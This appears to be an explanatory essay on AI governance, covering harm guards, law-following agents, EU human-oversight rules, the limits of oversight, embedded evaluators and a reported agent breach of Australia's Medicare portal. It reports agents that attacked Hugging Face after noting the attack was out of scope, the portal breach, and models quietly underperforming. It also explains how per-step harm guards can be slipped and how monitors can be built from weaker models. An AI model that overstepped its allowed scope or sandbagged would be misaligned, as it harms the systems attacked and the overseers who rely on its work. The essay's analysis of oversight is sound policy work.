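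Events have mostly supported him. GPT-6 Astra did well at a maze game by writing its own maze solver, and developers now sell agents because customers want whole jobs done. But his argument applies only where people are free to choose. Utah doesn't let an ordinary company's AI prescribe alone, however efficient it is. Such a ban has to cover competitors too, or the business will move to a state or country without one. Tools also remain valuable when people only need an answer. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, takes no actions in the world, yet two of its developers won a share of a Nobel Prize for it.

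*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious kind of tool called "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. Training would reward the system for explaining the world rather than for pleasing or imitating people.

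Scientists could question such a system directly. It could also guard against harm from an agent by estimating, before each action, the probability that the action would cause harm. The agent's software would block the action if that probability was above a set limit. Proposing this second use means accepting part of Gwern's argument, since the guard is useful only if people keep using agents.

The limit would have to be low. If it were 1%, an agent could take 100 actions that each had a 0.9% chance of causing harm, and the guard would allow them all. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one harm would be

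1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.60

A guard for long jobs would therefore have to consider the whole plan as well as each step. Anyone with access to a very good question-answering system could also turn it into an agent by writing a loop that repeatedly prompts it for the next action and carries that action out. Keeping AI a tool therefore means controlling the software that runs the model as well as the model itself.

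### Giving agents duties of their own

A tool that never acts still can't protect people from a user with bad intentions. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an employee ordered to shred evidence may refuse, but an obedient AI agent would do it. They argue that developers should design agents to be loyal to their users only within the law, and to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The law would impose duties directly on the agents without having to give them any rights.

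Earlier proposals of this kind would have required somebody to translate the law into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues observe that language models can read statutes as written. Osmond and Jego explain that Maas and Olasunkanmi have extended the idea to international law, with agents that refuse to violate a treaty.

An agent can understand a rule and still break it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was out of scope and then continued. A legal duty would give developers a reason to train agents better, but not a method for doing so. It also can't deter an agent that has nothing to lose, so the penalties would still have to fall on people and companies.

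Refusals also have drawbacks. Many laws are open to interpretation, and a cautious developer might make an agent refuse anything doubtful, including things a good lawyer would approve. A dictatorship could demand agents that follow its laws. Limiting the duties to serious prohibitions, such as those against fraud and violence, reduces both problems but leaves the agent free to break other laws.

### Keeping a person in charge

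The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit and medicine, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. For some uses of face recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

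These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them. They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Article 14 aims oversight at the risks from a system's intended purpose and from misuse the provider can reasonably foresee. Osmond and Jego object that an agent works out its own steps, so its developer cannot foresee them. They overstate this, because a developer can foresee that an agent with a company's passwords might misuse them, even if the developer doesn't know how. But they are right that a stated purpose constrains an agent much less than it does a face-recognition camera.

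Utah's draft requires more of a reviewer than Article 14 does in one respect. Under Utah's definition, review is not meaningful if the output goes ahead unless a clinician stops it, though Article 14's requirements include a stop button.

The costs of the three strategies are easier to compare on a single job. Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 simple prescriptions a month, and a physician takes two minutes to review one:

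| Strategy | Who decides on a prescription | Physicians' time per month | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool only | A physician | 333 hours | Tired physicians approve whatever they see |
| Agent with legal duties | The AI, which must refuse illegal requests | None | The AI prescribes badly but legally, or ignores its duties |
| Oversight by checking 10% | The AI, unless a physician reverses it | 33 hours | Nine prescriptions in ten get no review |

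An organisation can combine these approaches, as Utah does. It treats the system as a tool at first, then moves to oversight, and forbids certain prescriptions throughout. Saving 300 hours of physicians' time probably justifies the extra risk where mistakes do little harm, but it would not for chemotherapy.

Human reviewers also have reasons to defer to AI. Nonalgorithmic describes a study in which 652 adults read about a malpractice case involving a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided against the radiologist, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. A radiologist who knows this will be tempted to go along with the AI even when it seems wrong. The 72.9% figure fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's warnings were false alarms, so publishing a system's error rate may help make reviewers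 more willing to disagree with it.

### When overseers can't follow

All three strategies need somebody who can tell whether the system is doing well. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government take this for granted by assuming that the people who hold power and those who check it have roughly similar minds. A court can review a central bank's decision because judges can, with help, follow an economist's argument.

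Rost imagines giving a superintelligent system binding authority over some limited area of public life, and applies six tests, such as whether people could hold it accountable and shut it down. The arrangement fails four of them. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, by keeping the system within its area and making sure society could cope if it broke down. Rost sees no remedy for the other two. Citizens couldn't understand the reasons for its decisions, and they would live at the mercy of something far more capable than they are, even if it always treated them well. The separate checks would also tend to fail together, because courts, auditors and legislators would all be unable to follow what the system was doing.

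Does overseeing a system really require the ability to do what it does? Often it doesn't, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone looking for the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order will need 23 divisions to reach 83. Someone who already has the answer can check it with one multiplication:

83 × 97 = 8,051

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a spectacular example, because small programs that people understand can check a proof that nobody can read.

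People can also judge by results. A patient who knows nothing about skin can see whether her acne has cleared up. Rost discusses a similar theory of authority from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and objects that people must still be able to evaluate the results themselves. That is harder when the results take decades to appear, or when a single failure would be catastrophic.

For other work, checking is as hard as doing. To confirm that a chess move is the best one available, a player has to examine the alternatives, just as they would to find it. It is far easier to confirm that a program passes its tests than that it contains no hidden way in for an attacker. A formal proof could sometimes show that there is none, but only if somebody could state exactly what counts as one. It is also hard to detect when a model quietly does less than it can, because the reviewer never sees the better work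 it could have done.

An overseer can also have too much to read. The investigators of the July incident needed an AI model to read much of the record. Using a weaker but trusted model to watch a stronger one is a promising approach. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 usually ended up much better than the weaker model, though not as good as when it was trained on correct answers. The method worked poorly for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Rost acknowledges this line of research and accepts that some of the technical problems may be easier than they look.

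His argument therefore holds for some tasks and not for others. A regulator can take this into account by asking whether anyone can check a system's work, as well as what the system can do. When a job is hard to check and its mistakes are hard to undo, the system should only advise, however well it has done on other tasks.

### An actor in its own right

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think regulating one system at a time is not enough. They call AI the "Digital Gorilla" and count it as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They say policymakers treat AI sometimes as a product and sometimes as a platform or infrastructure, and so write rules that contradict one another. They would instead map how five forms of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) move among the four actors, and set up checks and balances among them, as a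 constitution does among the branches of government.

Lending shows what they have in mind. Suppose five banks each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If the banks make their mistakes independently, the share of good applicants whom all five reject is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

If five banks each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all five will reject one good applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, one good applicant in ten can't get a loan from any of them. Each bank's error rate is the same as before, so an inspector who visited the banks separately would find nothing new.

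One objection is that this way of talking shields companies. A firm trained the model, sells it and can withdraw it, and the banks chose to buy it. Describing the model as a centre of power in its own right draws attention away from all of them, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues can answer that they do not treat AI as a person and that they still count enterprises among the actors that need checking. A law such as California's AB 316 could also stop companies from using the idea as an excuse in court.

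That answer protects against the misuse but makes the fourth actor less necessary. A regulator could deal with the lending problem by limiting how many banks may rely on one model, or by requiring the model's developer to test for shared mistakes. Both rules apply to companies. A regulator can use the map to notice harms that no single company causes, even if no one accepts that AI is an actor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

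Outsiders can check a company's AI only if they have access to it. In October 2026, six staff of METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, began working inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The update also says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate.

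METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. By publishing this disagreement, METR did more than endorse Anthropic's conclusions.

Readers can't check METR's reasons, though, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it did. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers, a concern that is reasonable but also convenient for the company. The public has to judge METR by its record and independence.

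OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Because their scope is limited, the assessors may miss the worst problem.

So far, AI companies have let outside evaluators in by choice. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, includes a voluntary pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for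 the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start a month before they have common standards to apply.

### The Medicare portal

Auditors visit the companies, but the harm may happen elsewhere. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

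A small breach can be a valuable warning. If governments had known in June that an AI agent had broken into an official system, they could have asked what else such agents were doing, weeks before hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Utah requires a company to report a severe reaction to a prescription within 24 hours, but no one told the Australian government about a break-in at its own portal for about three months.

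A reporting deadline alone would not have been enough, because a company can report only what it has noticed. The rule also has to require monitoring. Near misses matter too, because an agent that almost gets into a hospital's records exposes the same weakness as one that succeeds. The State of Utah's slides for a public meeting on medical AI list the lack of a standard way to report near misses as one of the gaps in current regulation. Companies will resist publishing their near misses, since a list of them looks bad and may help attackers. Confidential reports to a regulator, which could warn other companies without naming the source, would address most of that concern.
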